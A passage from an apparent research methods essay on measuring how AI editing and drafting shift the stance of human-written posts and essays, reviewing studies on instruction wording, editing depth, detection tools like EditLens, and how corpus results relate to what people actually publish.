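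Companies rarely publish the usage data these weights require. Without it, reporting the lowest and highest δ among plausible models is better than averaging whichever models were convenient to run. A simple average of the nine models here would count Gemma, Llama, Qwen and OpenAI twice each and Ministral once, regardless of how often people use them.

The corpus should record each model's exact version and provider, the date of each run, the full instructions and the sampling settings. A product name such as "ChatGPT" is too vague, because the model behind it changes. Settings can differ even within a careful comparison. In IssueBench, eight models gave five responses per prompt at a setting that allows random variation, while Grok and DeepSeek gave one response per prompt at the most predictable setting. Röttger and colleagues first checked that five responses were more than they needed,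 and readers can judge that decision because the paper reports it.

Researchers also need to archive every output, including refusals and edits that reversed a text's stance, because companies withdraw hosted models and then nobody can generate the same texts again. Companies withdraw writing tools too. Tsirtsis and colleagues used LinkedIn's tool for improving posts as a real-world example of their improvement task, but LinkedIn has since dropped it and introduced a proofreader. Open models carry less of this risk because researchers can keep a copy of the model.

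Researchers can score archived edits again with better tools, even after the models that wrote them are gone. Röttger and colleagues found that newer models, such as Gemini-2.5-Flash, classified stance more accurately than the one they had used for their main results. But researchers can't use an archive to learn how a withdrawn model would have edited new posts, so it's worth including more topics and originals than the first study needs while the model is still available.

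## How does the instruction change the result?

The instruction strongly affects how much of a text a model changes. It probably affects the stance shift too, but there is less evidence for this because the main experiment on instructions measured wording and content but did not count changes of opinion.

### What each instruction permits

"AI-assisted" covers at least seven kinds of help, which differ in what the model may add, drop or soften.

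| Task | What the model may change | How the position can move |
|---|---|---|
| Correct grammar | Spelling, punctuation, agreement | Only by mistake, such as a lost "not" |
| Edit minimally | Wrong or unclear words as well | "I guess" becomes "I think" |
| Polish | Word choice and tone throughout | Slang, mockery and hedges disappear |
| Rewrite | Every sentence and their order | A concession or an aside drops out |
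| Expand | Adds reasons, examples, objections | New reasons strengthen it, new objections soften it |
| Complete | Writes everything after the opening | The model may choose the conclusion |
| Draft from a claim | Everything except the claim | The model chooses the reasons, tone and strength |

Correcting grammar does not require changing the argument, so any change of stance is an error. But a model asked to expand a text will almost always change the argument. If someone writes two sentences in favor of background checks and asks for two paragraphs, the model has to supply reasons, which may be stronger than any the writer would give.

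When the instruction is to complete a text, the result depends a lot on where the writer stopped. An opening that states a position constrains the model's conclusion more than one that only introduces the topic.

### Five instructions on 86 essays

Abdulhai and colleagues had models revise 86 student essays, which were newspaper op-eds for or against self-driving cars. The expert's comments, which the students also used for their own revisions, covered wording, claims and evidence. The researchers date the essays to 2021, but some may be older, because one describes a fatal 2018 Uber crash in Arizona as recent. Both dates are before ChatGPT's release.

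The researchers had gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku edit the first drafts under five instructions, each with and without the expert's comments. At one output per combination, that makes 2,580 edits.

| Name in the study | Instruction |
|---|---|
| General | "Revise the essay." |
| Minimal | "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." |
| Grammar | "Revise this essay for grammar." |
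| Completion | "The text is only the first paragraph. Finish the rest of the essay." |
| Expansion | "Expand on the ideas in the following draft with more detail and depth." |

The names of the minimal-edit and completion conditions are misleading. The paper describes minimal edits as making only necessary corrections, but the instruction was to rewrite the text at the same length. In the completion condition, the model received the whole draft and was falsely told that it was only the first paragraph. The sample completions repeat points from throughout the original essays.

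### How far the essays moved

The researchers compared the embeddings of each draft and its revision. The students' revisions shifted the embeddings slightly and in many directions, while the AI revisions shifted them further and in a common direction. These are the shifts for two of the models, measured with the embedding model MiniLM.

| Instruction | Expert's comments included | gpt-5-mini | gemini-2.5-flash |
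|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | No | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| Minimal | No | 0.240 | 0.347 |
| Minimal | Yes | 0.294 | 0.312 |
| Expansion | Yes | 0.383 | 0.354 |

Without the comments, the "minimal" instruction moved essays about five times as far as the grammar instruction with gpt-5-mini, and nine times as far with gemini-2.5-flash. With the comments, claude-haiku moved essays further under "minimal" (0.225) than under expansion (0.199). This makes sense because the "minimal" instruction begins with "Rewrite".

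On their project page, Abdulhai and colleagues report that models shift meaning more than people do, even when asked only for grammar edits. The size of that shift depends heavily on whether the model is given the expert's comments. On a second embedding model, whose scale differs from MiniLM's, the shift under the grammar instruction rose from 0.013 without the comments to 0.042 with them for gpt-5-mini, and from 0.012 to 0.033 for gemini-2.5-flash. The comments covered content as well as wording, so they conflicted with the instruction to edit only grammar. One sample "grammar" edit adds worries about hacking and lost jobs that the draft never mentioned. The expert had probably asked for a paragraph on opposition to the cars, because the student's own revision adds one too. People who ask a chatbot only to fix their grammar will probably see smaller changes.

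Word frequencies also changed a lot. The researchers again used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, this time to compare how often each word appears in the draft and the revision. Human revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude-haiku averaged 0.476 under the general instruction with comments. Under the "minimal" instruction with comments, the three models averaged between 0.570 and 0.616, so they changed the vocabulary more than claude-haiku did under the general instruction, even though "minimal" sounds like the lightest instruction.

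"Minimal" edits also cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent and increased adjectives by 40 to 87 percent. When students revised, no part of speech typically changed by more than 5 percent. Fewer pronouns means fewer phrases such as "I believe" and "in my opinion", which show that a claim is one person's view. Losing these phrases doesn't necessarily change the view. One student wrote that in their opinion it was too early to adopt self-driving cars. Gemini's expansion used "This essay argues" instead but still called adoption premature.

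### A large change of content can be a small change of stance

Let d be the vector from a draft's embedding to its revision's embedding. Let u be a vector of length 1 that points from the average essay against self-driving cars to the average essay in favor. The movement along the stance direction is

d · u = |d| × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Suppose an expansion has a shift of 0.36 at an angle of 87 degrees, and a grammar edit has a shift of 0.05 that points straight along u (the angles are invented). The expansion moves the essay by 0.02 toward "in favor", and the grammar edit moves it by 0.05. A ranking of instructions by total shift would get their effect on stance backwards.

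Abdulhai and colleagues interpret the common direction of the AI revisions as a move toward supporting self-driving cars, but their charts give some reason to doubt this. The students argued both sides, so an essay that only switched sides would move toward other human essays. The AI revisions instead moved to an area of the chart with no human essays. A shared change in style or structure explains this better than a change of opinion, although a two-dimensional chart can't rule out that both happened.

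The emotional vocabulary doesn't show a clear direction either. General revisions with comments contained 37 to 54 percent more positive words, but also 24 to 38 percent more negative ones.

### One essay under every instruction

We have to read the essays to see what happened to the opinions. One student opened her essay with a car crash that injured friends of her roommate. She weighed the benefits of self-driving cars and concluded that she was wary of them and wouldn't buy one. The table shows the final stance in her own revision and in each of gpt-5-mini's five edits.

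| Version | Position |
|---|---|
| First draft | Wary of self-driving cars, would not buy one |
| Student's revision | Society should not popularize them, would not buy one |
| Grammar | Wary, would not buy one |
| Minimal | Wary, would not buy one |
| General | Supports developing and carefully integrating them, would not buy one now |
| Completion | Supports regulated deployment, would not buy one until they are reliable |
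| Expansion | Favors "cautious, regulated introduction", would not buy one until safeguards exist |

Three of the instructions turned wariness into conditional support and a refusal into a delay. The student wrote that she finds driving calming and enjoyable, which better technology wouldn't change, but in the edited versions she would buy a car once it is safe enough.

Instructions that allowed heavier editing didn't always change the position more. Another student called self-driving cars more of a hindrance to society than a help. The general edit kept the judgment that the risks outweigh the benefits, while the "minimal" edit weakened this to a claim that the cars "present serious trade-offs". Even the grammar edit limited the claim to "the near term".

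The paper and its appendices don't report how many of the 86 essays changed sides. The appendices print 24 complete AI edits of six essays, and only the three edits of the roommate essay described above change sides. Abdulhai and colleagues chose the six essays to show a range of student voices, so 3 in 24 is not an estimate of how often this happens.

The paper's best-known example is also ambiguous enough that two careful annotators could score it differently. During a grammar edit, claude-haiku reversed a student's comparison of drawbacks and benefits but kept the claim that America wasn't ready for self-driving cars, so the edited text contradicts itself.

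Counting the essays that changed sides would have been worthwhile. If 10 percent of the 86 had done so under one instruction, the margin of error would have been about 6 percentage points, precise enough to distinguish a rare accident from a common outcome. But the count would still cover only one topic, and a model that softens opposition to a new technology may treat abortion or taxes differently, so these essays can't provide a stance signature.

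### Matching the human revision to the instruction

The students' revisions are the experiment's greatest strength. As in a comparison of two models, the draft's score cancels out:

(AI − draft) − (student − draft) = AI − student.

Suppose the roommate essay scores 0.35 as a draft, 0.20 after the student's revision and 0.60 after the model's general edit. The model raised the draft's score by 0.25. Subtracting the effect of human revision increases the AI effect to 0.40, because the student's revision moved the score 0.15 in the opposite direction.

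The students' revisions are a fair control only when the model gets a similar instruction. The students revised for content using an expert's comments, so their revisions can be compared with the model's when it gets the general instruction and the same comments. A grammar edit should be compared with a human proofreader's work. Otherwise, a model that only corrects grammar could appear to suppress content changes it wasn't asked to make.

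### Different wordings of one task

Researchers might treat "Improve this post" and "make this post more engaging" as the same task, but a model can respond to them differently. Each wording is a sample from the many ways people could phrase the request, so adding posts doesn't make up for having few wordings.

Suppose three wordings produce shifts of 0.03, 0.06 and 0.12. The average is 0.07, with a standard deviation of 0.046 between wordings. If the researcher treats the wordings as a random sample, the 95 percent margin is

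4.30 × 0.046 / √3 ≈ 0.11,

where 4.30 is the multiplier for three observations. The average shift could be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.18, even if each of the three numbers comes from 100,000 posts. With ten wordings and the same spread, the margin would shrink to about 0.03. Tsirtsis and colleagues included prompt wording in their regression, which is the right approach, but three wordings per task are too few to say much about a fourth.

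Telling the model to preserve the meaning isn't enough to prevent shifts. In the study by Tsirtsis and colleagues, the standing instruction included this requirement, but Gemma still reversed the stance of most of the posts against feminism.

This doesn't show whether the request reduces the shift, because the researchers didn't run the same edits without it. Abdulhai and colleagues never included it, but the essays, models and tasks in their study are too different for a comparison. I suspect the request helps most when the task itself is light. A model asked both to keep the meaning and to make a hesitant post more engaging has to give up one of them. To test this, researchers could run every instruction on the same originals with and without the sentence "Keep my opinion exactly as it is", and compare the two values of δ.

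### Prompts that carry an opinion

A prompt can also imply a position that the researcher didn't intend. Chalkidis (2026) tested this in *Templated or fully synthetic?* by asking GPT 5.4 mini and Grok 4.3 about six political topics with two kinds of prompt. Templated prompts insert a fixed phrase into a sentence such as "Write an essay about X". Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the synthetic prompts as complete requests after seeing real ones from chat logs. Each kind had 2,700 prompts, covering requests for writing help, information and opinions. Three other language models scored the responses from −2 to 2, with 0 as neutral.

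The two kinds of prompt gave different results even when both were meant to be neutral. These are GPT 5.4 mini's average scores for writing help, with words instead of plus and minus signs to show direction.

| Topic | Direction | Templated | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Toward urgent action | 1.56 | 0.06 |
| Russia and Ukraine | Toward Ukraine | 1.36 | 0.02 |
| Immigration | Toward more open policies | 0.46 | 0.00 |
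| Israel and Palestine | Toward Palestinians | 0.32 | 0.00 |

Across all 18 combinations of topic and task with neutral prompts, GPT 5.4 mini's scores differed by 0.42 points on average, and the templated prompts gave the less neutral result in 14. Chalkidis attributes this to the inserted phrases. For climate change, the phrase was "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which presupposes that a response is needed. When the prompts were deliberately one-sided, the gap was about as large but had no consistent direction.

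It isn't certain that the synthetic prompts give a more accurate answer. Chalkidis defined a neutral prompt as an even-handed one, so if some of these prompts asked outright for both sides, a balanced essay would partly reflect the model following instructions. There were too few real prompts to settle this, since only 7 of the 54 combinations of topic, task and user stance had more than 50. The synthetic prompts did seem more realistic than the templated ones, though. When three people ranked sets of prompts by how likely a real person was to have typed them, the synthetic prompts did about as well as real ones (average ranks of 1.26 and 1.25) and better than the templated ones (1.53).

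IssueBench also uses templates, but Chalkidis wrote new phrases for this study, so the 0.42 points can't be used to correct IssueBench's results. They can't be used to correct a δ either, because the models had no human text to edit.

The same problem can affect a reference corpus. "Improve this post about the need for gun control" indicates which side to favor, so editing instructions should leave out the topic, as in "Improve this post". This is harder for drafting, because the claim is part of the prompt. If a researcher summarizes "I guess they should run a check on you" as "Background checks save lives", most of the shift may have happened before the model starts drafting. Scoring both the extracted claim and the draft separates the shift introduced at each step.

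### A grid of instructions

A corpus for population estimates should cover all seven tasks, with instructions worded to match each task's name. The instructions below are examples, and each needs several alternatives.

| Task | Example instruction | Text the model receives | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grammar | Correct spelling, grammar and punctuation only. | Whole original | Proofread copy |
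| Edit minimally | Fix what is wrong or unclear and leave the rest. | Whole original | Light edit |
| Polish | Make this read better. | Whole original | Author's revision |
| Rewrite | Rewrite this at about the same length. | Whole original | Another person's rewrite |
| Expand | Make this about twice as long. | Whole original | Author's longer version |
| Complete | Finish this. | Opening only | Rest of the original |
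| Draft from a claim | Write a post that makes this point. | One-sentence claim | Whole original |

Running each task with and without the request to keep the opinion gives 14 cells. Each cell has ten wordings, but researchers don't need to try every wording on every text. If each of 400 originals gets two randomly chosen wordings per cell, that makes 11,200 edits per model and still tests each wording on about 80 originals in each cell.

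Each cell needs its own entry in the results. Here is an invented example entry for polishing posts about gun control without asking the model to keep the opinion.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| δ, posts against | +0.08 (0.03 to 0.14 across wordings) |
| δ, posts in favor | +0.02 (0.00 to 0.04 across wordings) |
| Changed from against to in favor | 9% |
| Changed from in favor to against | 1% |
| δ of the human revisions | +0.01 |
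| Edits that followed the instruction, by human check | 94% |

The entry should include the full instructions, the exact model version, and any comments the model saw. Abdulhai and colleagues name Claude 3.5 Haiku in their charts but Claude Haiku 4.5 in their sample essays, so it is unclear which model produced the results. If a study reports embedding shifts or word divergence, these belong in separate columns labeled as changes of content or wording.

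Researchers should publish the cells separately even if they also report an average, because people probably ask for grammar correction more often than for completion.

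## Does heavier editing mean a larger shift?

Heavier editing probably means a larger shift on average, because a model that replaces more words has more chances to change the argument. But no published study seems to plot stance shift against editing depth, and exceptions are easy to find, since one added word can reverse a position and a complete rewording can preserve it.

### Measures of editing depth

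*Editing depth* is how much of a text an edit changes. The simplest measure is the *edit ratio*. It is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the original into the edited version, divided by the number of words in the longer text. The ratio is 0 when the texts are identical and 1 when the edit keeps nothing.

The invented post about background checks works as an example: "Not a gun hater, but yeah, I guess they should run a check on you before you buy one." The polished version was "I'm not against guns, but I think sellers should run a background check before you buy one." Getting from the first to the second takes ten changes:

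- four to rework "Not a gun hater"
- one to drop "yeah"
- two to replace "guess they"
- one to add "background"
- two to drop "on you"

The original is the longer text, with 19 words, so the edit ratio is 10/19 = 0.53. Inserting "not" after "should" is one change and makes the post 20 words long, so the ratio is 1/20 = 0.05. The stance scores below are invented, as before.

| Version | Edit ratio | Change in stance score |
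|---|---|---|
| "Not" inserted | 0.05 | −0.40 |
| Polished | 0.53 | +0.05 |
| Rewritten to be more engaging | 0.84 | +0.20 |
| Drafted from the main claim | 1.00 | +0.31 |

The shift grows with editing depth in the last three rows, but the lightest edit has the largest shift. In a 200-word post, the same "not" would give a ratio of only 0.005.

The *share of sentences changed* is easier to explain and matches estimates of α based on sentence counts. But a new comma counts as much as a full rewrite. The post is a single sentence, so both the polished version and the one with the "not" score 100 percent.

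*Embedding distance* is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings. It gives less weight to synonym swaps than the edit ratio does, but it can barely change when an edit adds or removes a "not".

*EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) used embedding distance alongside a measure called soft n-grams, which is the share of short phrases in the edited text that closely resemble a phrase in the original. Deleting text doesn't lower that share. If a model removes the sentence in which a writer concedes a point to the other side, the measure shows no edit, even though the post has become more one-sided.

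To check both measures, Thai and colleagues had three people compare pairs of AI edits of the same text and choose the one with more AI editing. Agreement was 0.67 when they treated embedding distance as a fourth annotator and 0.66 when they used soft n-grams instead, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The annotators judged the amount of AI editing, so these results don't show that either measure tracks changes of opinion.

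A single number also hides how an edit is distributed. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, split depth into scope Q, the share of words affected, and intensity M, the average size of the change to those words:

S = Q × M.

An edit that changes 80 percent of the words slightly (Q = 0.80, M = 0.25) and one that changes 20 percent completely (Q = 0.20, M = 1) both give S = 0.20. The light, broad edit probably affects tone throughout, while the concentrated one may replace the writer's main reason. A stance corpus would benefit from recording Q and M separately.

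Their labels still miss deletions, because each label attaches to a word in the edited text and a deleted word isn't in that text. Adding "not" to the 19-word post gives S = 0.05, and deleting it again gives S = 0.

### Requested and measured depth

Researchers can't rely on the depth they asked for as a measure of how heavily a text was edited. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, had five models polish 300 human texts to specified depths. Some prompts described the depth with words such as "minor" or "major", and others gave the exact number of words to edit. The table shows the average edit distance for two of the models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

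| Request | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely minor polish | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Minor polish | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Major polish | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Edit 10% of the words | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Edit 50% of the words | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Edit 75% of the words | 0.38 | 0.49 |

GPT-4o changed about as much text when asked for a "minor" polish as when told to edit 75 percent of the words. It also edited more than Llama on small requests and less on large ones, so comparing the two models at the same requested depth would compare edits of different sizes. These models are old, and newer ones may count words better, but a researcher can check this by measuring how much each output changed.

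This dataset would be a poor starting point for a stance study because it may lack the edits that changed an argument most. Saha and Feizi wanted to test AI detectors on text that keeps its meaning, so they removed every polished text whose embedding similarity to the original was below 0.85. That left only 212 of a possible 300 major polishes by Llama-3.1-70B.

### The GEN corpus

The largest of these experiments on depth concerns style. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) introduces a corpus called GEN to test whether AI-edited text resembles AI-generated text. The corpus covers five kinds of writing: Wikipedia articles, WikiHow guides, scientific abstracts from arXiv, Reddit answers to questions, and Reddit short stories.

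From each of the five domains, they took 200 human originals and had three open models edit them: Qwen-2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B. They used 31 prompts of eight types:

| Type of edit | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Tone and style | 6 |
| Adding detail | 6 |
| Concision | 5 |
| Fluency and flow | 4 |
| Clarity and precision | 4 |
| Paraphrasing | 3 |
| Structure and organization | 2 |
| Grammar and mechanics | 1 |

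Each prompt came with a target edit ratio of 30, 50 or 70 percent. That makes 1,000 × 31 × 3 × 3 = 279,000 edits. The researchers set aside the edits of 20 originals to train classifiers, which left 273,420 for analysis. For comparison, they had eight models generate about 40,000 texts from prompts such as an article's title.

The models edited the texts much more heavily than requested. Only 9 percent of the texts had ratios between 20 and 40 percent, whereas a third would have been near 30 percent if the models had met their targets. Another 52 percent had ratios between 60 and 80 percent. Shan and colleagues sensibly used the measured ratio in their analysis.

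They then compared 14 features of style, of which two matter most here. *Lexical diversity* is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. *Entropy* measures how varied and evenly spread the vocabulary is:

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w),

where p(w) is the share of the text that consists of the word w.

Generated texts had higher diversity than human texts, by about two standard deviations, and higher entropy, by about one. Edited texts had slightly higher diversity than their originals (d = 0.24) but lower entropy (d = −0.28). Here d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, so the directions of these effects can be compared directly with those for generated texts, but their sizes can't.

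Length may explain part of the difference in direction. A shorter text repeats fewer words, which raises diversity, but it also contains fewer different words, which lowers entropy. The results by type of edit fit this explanation.

| Type of edit | Word count (d) | Lexical diversity (d) | Entropy (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concision | −0.70 | +0.80 | −0.61 |
| Clarity and precision | −0.47 | +0.66 | −0.17 |
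| Grammar and mechanics | +0.03 | −0.30 | +0.03 |
| Adding detail | +0.19 | +0.07 | +0.47 |

Editing made arXiv abstracts longer on average and raised both their diversity and their entropy, as generation does. GPT-OSS-120B also raised entropy, while keeping length roughly constant. The drop in entropy is therefore an average over particular prompts, domains and models, and a different mix could reverse it.

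One of the paper's main results looks unreliable. The paper reports that editing changes lexical density, the share of content words, more than any other feature, with a large fall (d = −3.10). But density rises for seven of the eight types of edit in its breakdown and is practically unchanged for grammar edits. Density can't fall sharply on average across all texts if no type of edit lowers it more than slightly, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

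### Is generated text the far end of the scale?

Shan and colleagues also trained a classifier on the 14 features to distinguish edited texts from generated ones. If deeper editing gradually turned human writing into generated writing, the classifier should mistake more of the heavily edited texts for generated ones. The table shows the percentage of edited texts that it labeled correctly. It also gives results for a small version of EditLens, a model that Thai and colleagues trained to rate AI involvement on a single scale.

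| Measured edit ratio | Texts | Style classifier | EditLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 6,416 | 92.7% | 99.8% |
| 20–40% | 25,789 | 91.7% | 92.6% |
| 40–60% | 96,223 | 93.0% | 70.7% |
| 60–80% | 141,718 | 93.6% | 46.2% |
| 80% or more | 3,274 | 91.8% | 40.5% |

The style classifier was about as accurate on the heaviest edits as on the lightest. EditLens confused edits with generated text more often as the edits got heavier, which is less surprising because it was trained to place both on one scale.

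A classifier trained only on human and generated texts labeled 8.5 percent of the most lightly edited texts as AI-generated, compared with 32.4 percent of those with ratios of 60–80 percent. Deeper editing made the style somewhat more like that of generated text, but the classifier still labeled about two thirds of the texts in the 60–80 percent group as human.

These are features of style, and a text's style can change without its stance changing. Few Wikipedia articles or WikiHow guides take a side that a stance scorer could measure. The generated texts also weren't drafts of the human originals, so Shan and colleagues set their edit ratio to 1 by convention rather than measuring it.

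Still, the results are a reason not to treat generated text as the far end of a scale that begins with light editing. A researcher who has measured the shift for light edits and for AI drafts can't find the shift for a moderate rewrite by interpolating between them. When a model drafts a text, most of the argument comes from the model, so the shift could be larger or smaller than the shift from editing, or in the opposite direction.

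### Estimating depth without the original

Researchers can calculate an edit ratio for every text in their corpus, but not for a post published today, because they don't have the unedited version. EditLens estimates the depth of editing from the edited text alone. *Is ChatGPT Involved in Texts?* proposed an earlier estimator, the Polish Ratio, for abstracts polished by ChatGPT.

To train EditLens, Thai and colleagues collected human texts from before 2022, including reviews, news articles and stories. They had GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash edit these texts using 303 prompts, and also generate new ones. They measured how much each edit changed the text with embedding distance or soft n-grams, then trained language models to predict that measurement without seeing the original. The best versions use a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters and give each text a score from 0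 to 1.

EditLens scores correlated at 0.80 with edit distance on Saha and Feizi's AI-polished texts. That leaves about a third of the variation in edit distance unexplained, so the scores are more useful for large groups of texts than for individual posts. Three of the four EditLens authors are affiliated with Pangram Labs, which makes AI detectors, but Shan and colleagues independently found that the smaller public version was good at separating human from edited text.

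EditLens also gave a plausible ranking of edits made with Grammarly, a real writing assistant. The researchers applied nine of its default prompts to 197 human texts. "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, and "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced the highest.

The EditLens score measures how far AI has moved a text from human writing, so it doesn't always match the edit ratio. On average, the score rose by 0.38 when AI edited a human text and fell by 0.05 when AI edited an AI-generated text. EditLens therefore can't reliably show how much a further AI edit changed an AI-generated text.

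Human revision causes the opposite problem, because Bao and colleagues' estimator reports almost no depth however much the student rewrote. When they tested it on the 86 student essays about self-driving cars, the students' first and second drafts both scored 0.011, while AI-edited versions averaged 0.594. This difference is useful for detecting AI, but a human-revision control needs an edit ratio calculated from both drafts.

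EditLens scores usually fall when people revise AI-generated text, and expert revisions lowered them by 0.33 on average. A middling score could therefore come from a human post that AI polished or an AI draft that a person revised. The argument was originally the person's in the first case but may have come from the model in the second, so the two texts could have very different stance shifts.

### Matching the corpus to published texts

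An estimate of editing depth helps researchers weight each kind of edit correctly. They run the same estimator on the published texts and on the edited texts in their corpus, and sort both into bands by score. They then weight the paired shift in each band by that band's share of the AI-modified published texts, as they would groups of originals.

Published posts and the corpus need the same measure of editing depth. An EditLens score of 0.4 and an edit ratio of 0.4 are on different scales, so matching one to the other would give the wrong mix of editing depths and distort the population estimate.

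Lightly edited texts are the hardest to count because detectors often score them as human. With the small version of EditLens, Shan and colleagues found that 58 percent of texts with edit ratios up to 20 percent scored in the human range, compared with 1.4 percent of those with ratios of 60–80 percent. Suppose half of a population's AI-modified texts fall in the lower band and half in the higher one. EditLens would detect about 42 percent of the light edits and 99 percent of the heavy ones, so light edits would make up only 30 percent of the texts it detected.

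Researchers can correct for this with recognition rates from their own corpus, much as they correct a stance scorer with its error rates. But these rates depend on the kind of text and the editing model. When EditLens scored emails, which were not in its training data, its average F1 for distinguishing human, edited and generated texts fell from 0.904 to 0.866. For texts from a Llama model that was also not used in training, F1 fell to 0.850.

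In GEN, EditLens placed 40 percent of Llama's edits in the AI-generated range, compared with 12 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's. Some of that gap may come from real differences in how heavily the models edit, but researchers should check this before using one set of rates for every model. Comparing posts of the same topic and length would also help, because an estimator trained mostly on longer texts may be less accurate on tweets.

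### How to measure stance shift against depth

The closest available evidence is the trial by Abdulhai and colleagues on money and happiness, which compared people who had no chatbot, people who used one only as a reference, and heavy users. But these groups differ in how much help they had rather than in measured changes to a finished text.

To test this directly, researchers could start with 400 posts per topic, half on each side according to human labels. Several models would edit every post at a range of requested depths, with otherwise identical instructions. Researchers would then sort the edits by measured depth. Since models tend to miss the requested depth, researchers should generate additional light edits until every depth band has enough texts. They shouldn't look at the stance scores while choosing which edits to keep.

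The comparison should use several edits of the same original. Suppose a model rewrites hostile posts heavily and shifts them by 0.12, but edits polite posts lightly and shifts them by 0.02 (invented numbers). A chart of all posts would show the shift rising with depth even if editing a given post more heavily had no effect on its stance. A regression can account for this by giving each original its own baseline:

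shiftᵢⱼ = aᵢ + f(dᵢⱼ) + eᵢⱼ.

Here aᵢ is the baseline for post i, dᵢⱼ is the measured depth of its edit j, eᵢⱼ is the remaining variation, and f is the curve that relates depth to shift. The researchers shouldn't assume that f is a straight line, because the shift may level off once the model has replaced most of the writer's wording. They should also fit a separate curve for each model, type of edit and side of a topic, since adding reasons and cutting text can have the same depth but opposite effects.

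Scorer error could make the shift appear to grow with editing depth when it doesn't. If the scorer rates lightly edited posts 0.01 too high and heavily edited ones 0.05 too high, the measured shift would be 0.04 larger for the heavily edited posts even if no opinion had changed. The human-labeled sample therefore has to include pairs from every depth band.

Edits that reverse a post's stance have to stay in the analysis. Excluding them, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did in their main results, would flatten the curve if heavy edits reverse more posts than light ones. The results should also include the share of reversals in each band and the spread of the shifts.

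If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 0.15 and the bands are treated as independent samples, 400 edits per band would let researchers estimate the difference between two bands to within about ±0.02. Plotting a human revision of each post on the same chart, by its edit ratio, would show whether people also change their position more when they revise more heavily. AI drafts from a one-sentence claim should appear as a separate point, with no line connecting them to the edits.

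## Do simulated edits match what people publish?

Simulated edits match published writing best when someone gives a chatbot a finished text and publishes the first answer unchanged. Many people instead decide whether to use AI at all, reject suggestions, ask again, edit the answer and combine it with their own sentences. A corpus usually contains one or a few model outputs per text and counts all of them, including those a writer might reject.

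The 17 technical writers in *Look Before You Prompt, and After* (2026) described assembling software tutorials from parts of many chatbot responses. In *Script&Shift* (2025), a comparison of writing interfaces, people using an ordinary chat window often sent their prompts again, apparently because the first answers disappointed them. So the output stored in a corpus may be one a real writer would have thrown away.

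### What people ask for

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify about 1.1 million messages from May 2024 to June 2025, one from each sampled conversation. Writing accounted for about 28 percent of them, and its share fell from 36 percent in July 2024 to 24 percent a year later. In about two thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to modify text they supplied, and in a third they asked for new text.

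The two thirds include translations, summaries and generated arguments. Requests to edit or critique a text made up 10.6 percent of all messages, or about 38 percent of writing requests. Some of these asked only for a critique, which changes the text only if the writer acts on it. A corpus weighted two thirds toward editing would probably contain too much editing and too little drafting.

These shares also count messages rather than texts. Suppose, for illustration, that an edit takes one message and a draft takes three. Six editing messages and three drafting messages would then produce six edited texts and one draft, so edits would make up 67 percent of the messages but 86 percent of the texts. Many of the texts are private emails that are never published. The data cover only personal ChatGPT accounts, which leaves out business accounts and the assistants built into other software.

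The balance may have changed since then. OpenAI (2026) reports that creating written and visual materials was still the most common work use on personal plans in the first quarter of 2026, but that its share was declining.

The answer also depends on the kind of writing. People wrote short stories in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), and 38 percent of their requests to the chatbot were for editing, 30 percent for drafting and only 3 percent for spelling or grammar checks. Someone writing to a newspaper may want more proofreading and less invention.

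*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) cites an analysis of real writing sessions in which a few kinds of follow-up request accounted for most of the collaboration. If that is also true of opinion writing, a corpus could simulate the later rounds of many real sessions by adding a handful of follow-ups, such as "make it shorter".

### Which outputs people keep

If rᵢ is the probability that a writer publishes edit i, the average shift among published edits is

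Σ rᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ) / Σ rᵢ.

This equals δ only if writers' decisions to publish an edit are unrelated to the size and direction of its shift. In an invented example, a model edits 100 posts, shifting 60 by 0.02 and 40 by 0.15, so δ is 0.072. Writers keep 90 percent of the small shifts but only half of the large ones. They publish 74 edits with an average shift of 0.055, and α also falls because the other 26 writers post their own words. The total effect is 43 percent smaller than the estimate from the corpus.

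The experiments by Röttger and colleagues show little sign of such careful filtering. The researchers told writers to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but writers changed it only 23 percent of the time, and most of those edits were minor. Writers preferred the AI version in 63 percent of cases and their own paragraph in 16 percent. When the researchers put the rejected AI paragraphs back and removed the writers' edits, readers' impressions shifted in much the same way. Raw model output was therefore a good substitute for approved text in this study.

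Simulated edits may be a worse guide to what people publish outside the study. The participants had little to lose, and Röttger and colleagues expect people to edit more carefully when their job or reputation is at stake. Every participant also had to look at an AI version, while in ordinary life people with strong opinions may never ask for one.

Writers may even prefer the edits that shift their opinion more. In a follow-up with 769 writers, the researchers generated several AI paragraphs at a time and automatically chose the one likely to distort the writer's position least. This reduced the exaggeration of writers' positions from 7.4 to 3.4 points on a 100-point scale, but writers preferred the AI version less often (48.8 percent of cases, down from 58.9 percent). The chosen paragraphs also seemed less clear and less confident, so writers may have liked them less because the prose was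 less lively, not because the opinion was weaker. If real users do prefer edits that shift their opinion more, δ estimated from unselected outputs is too low.

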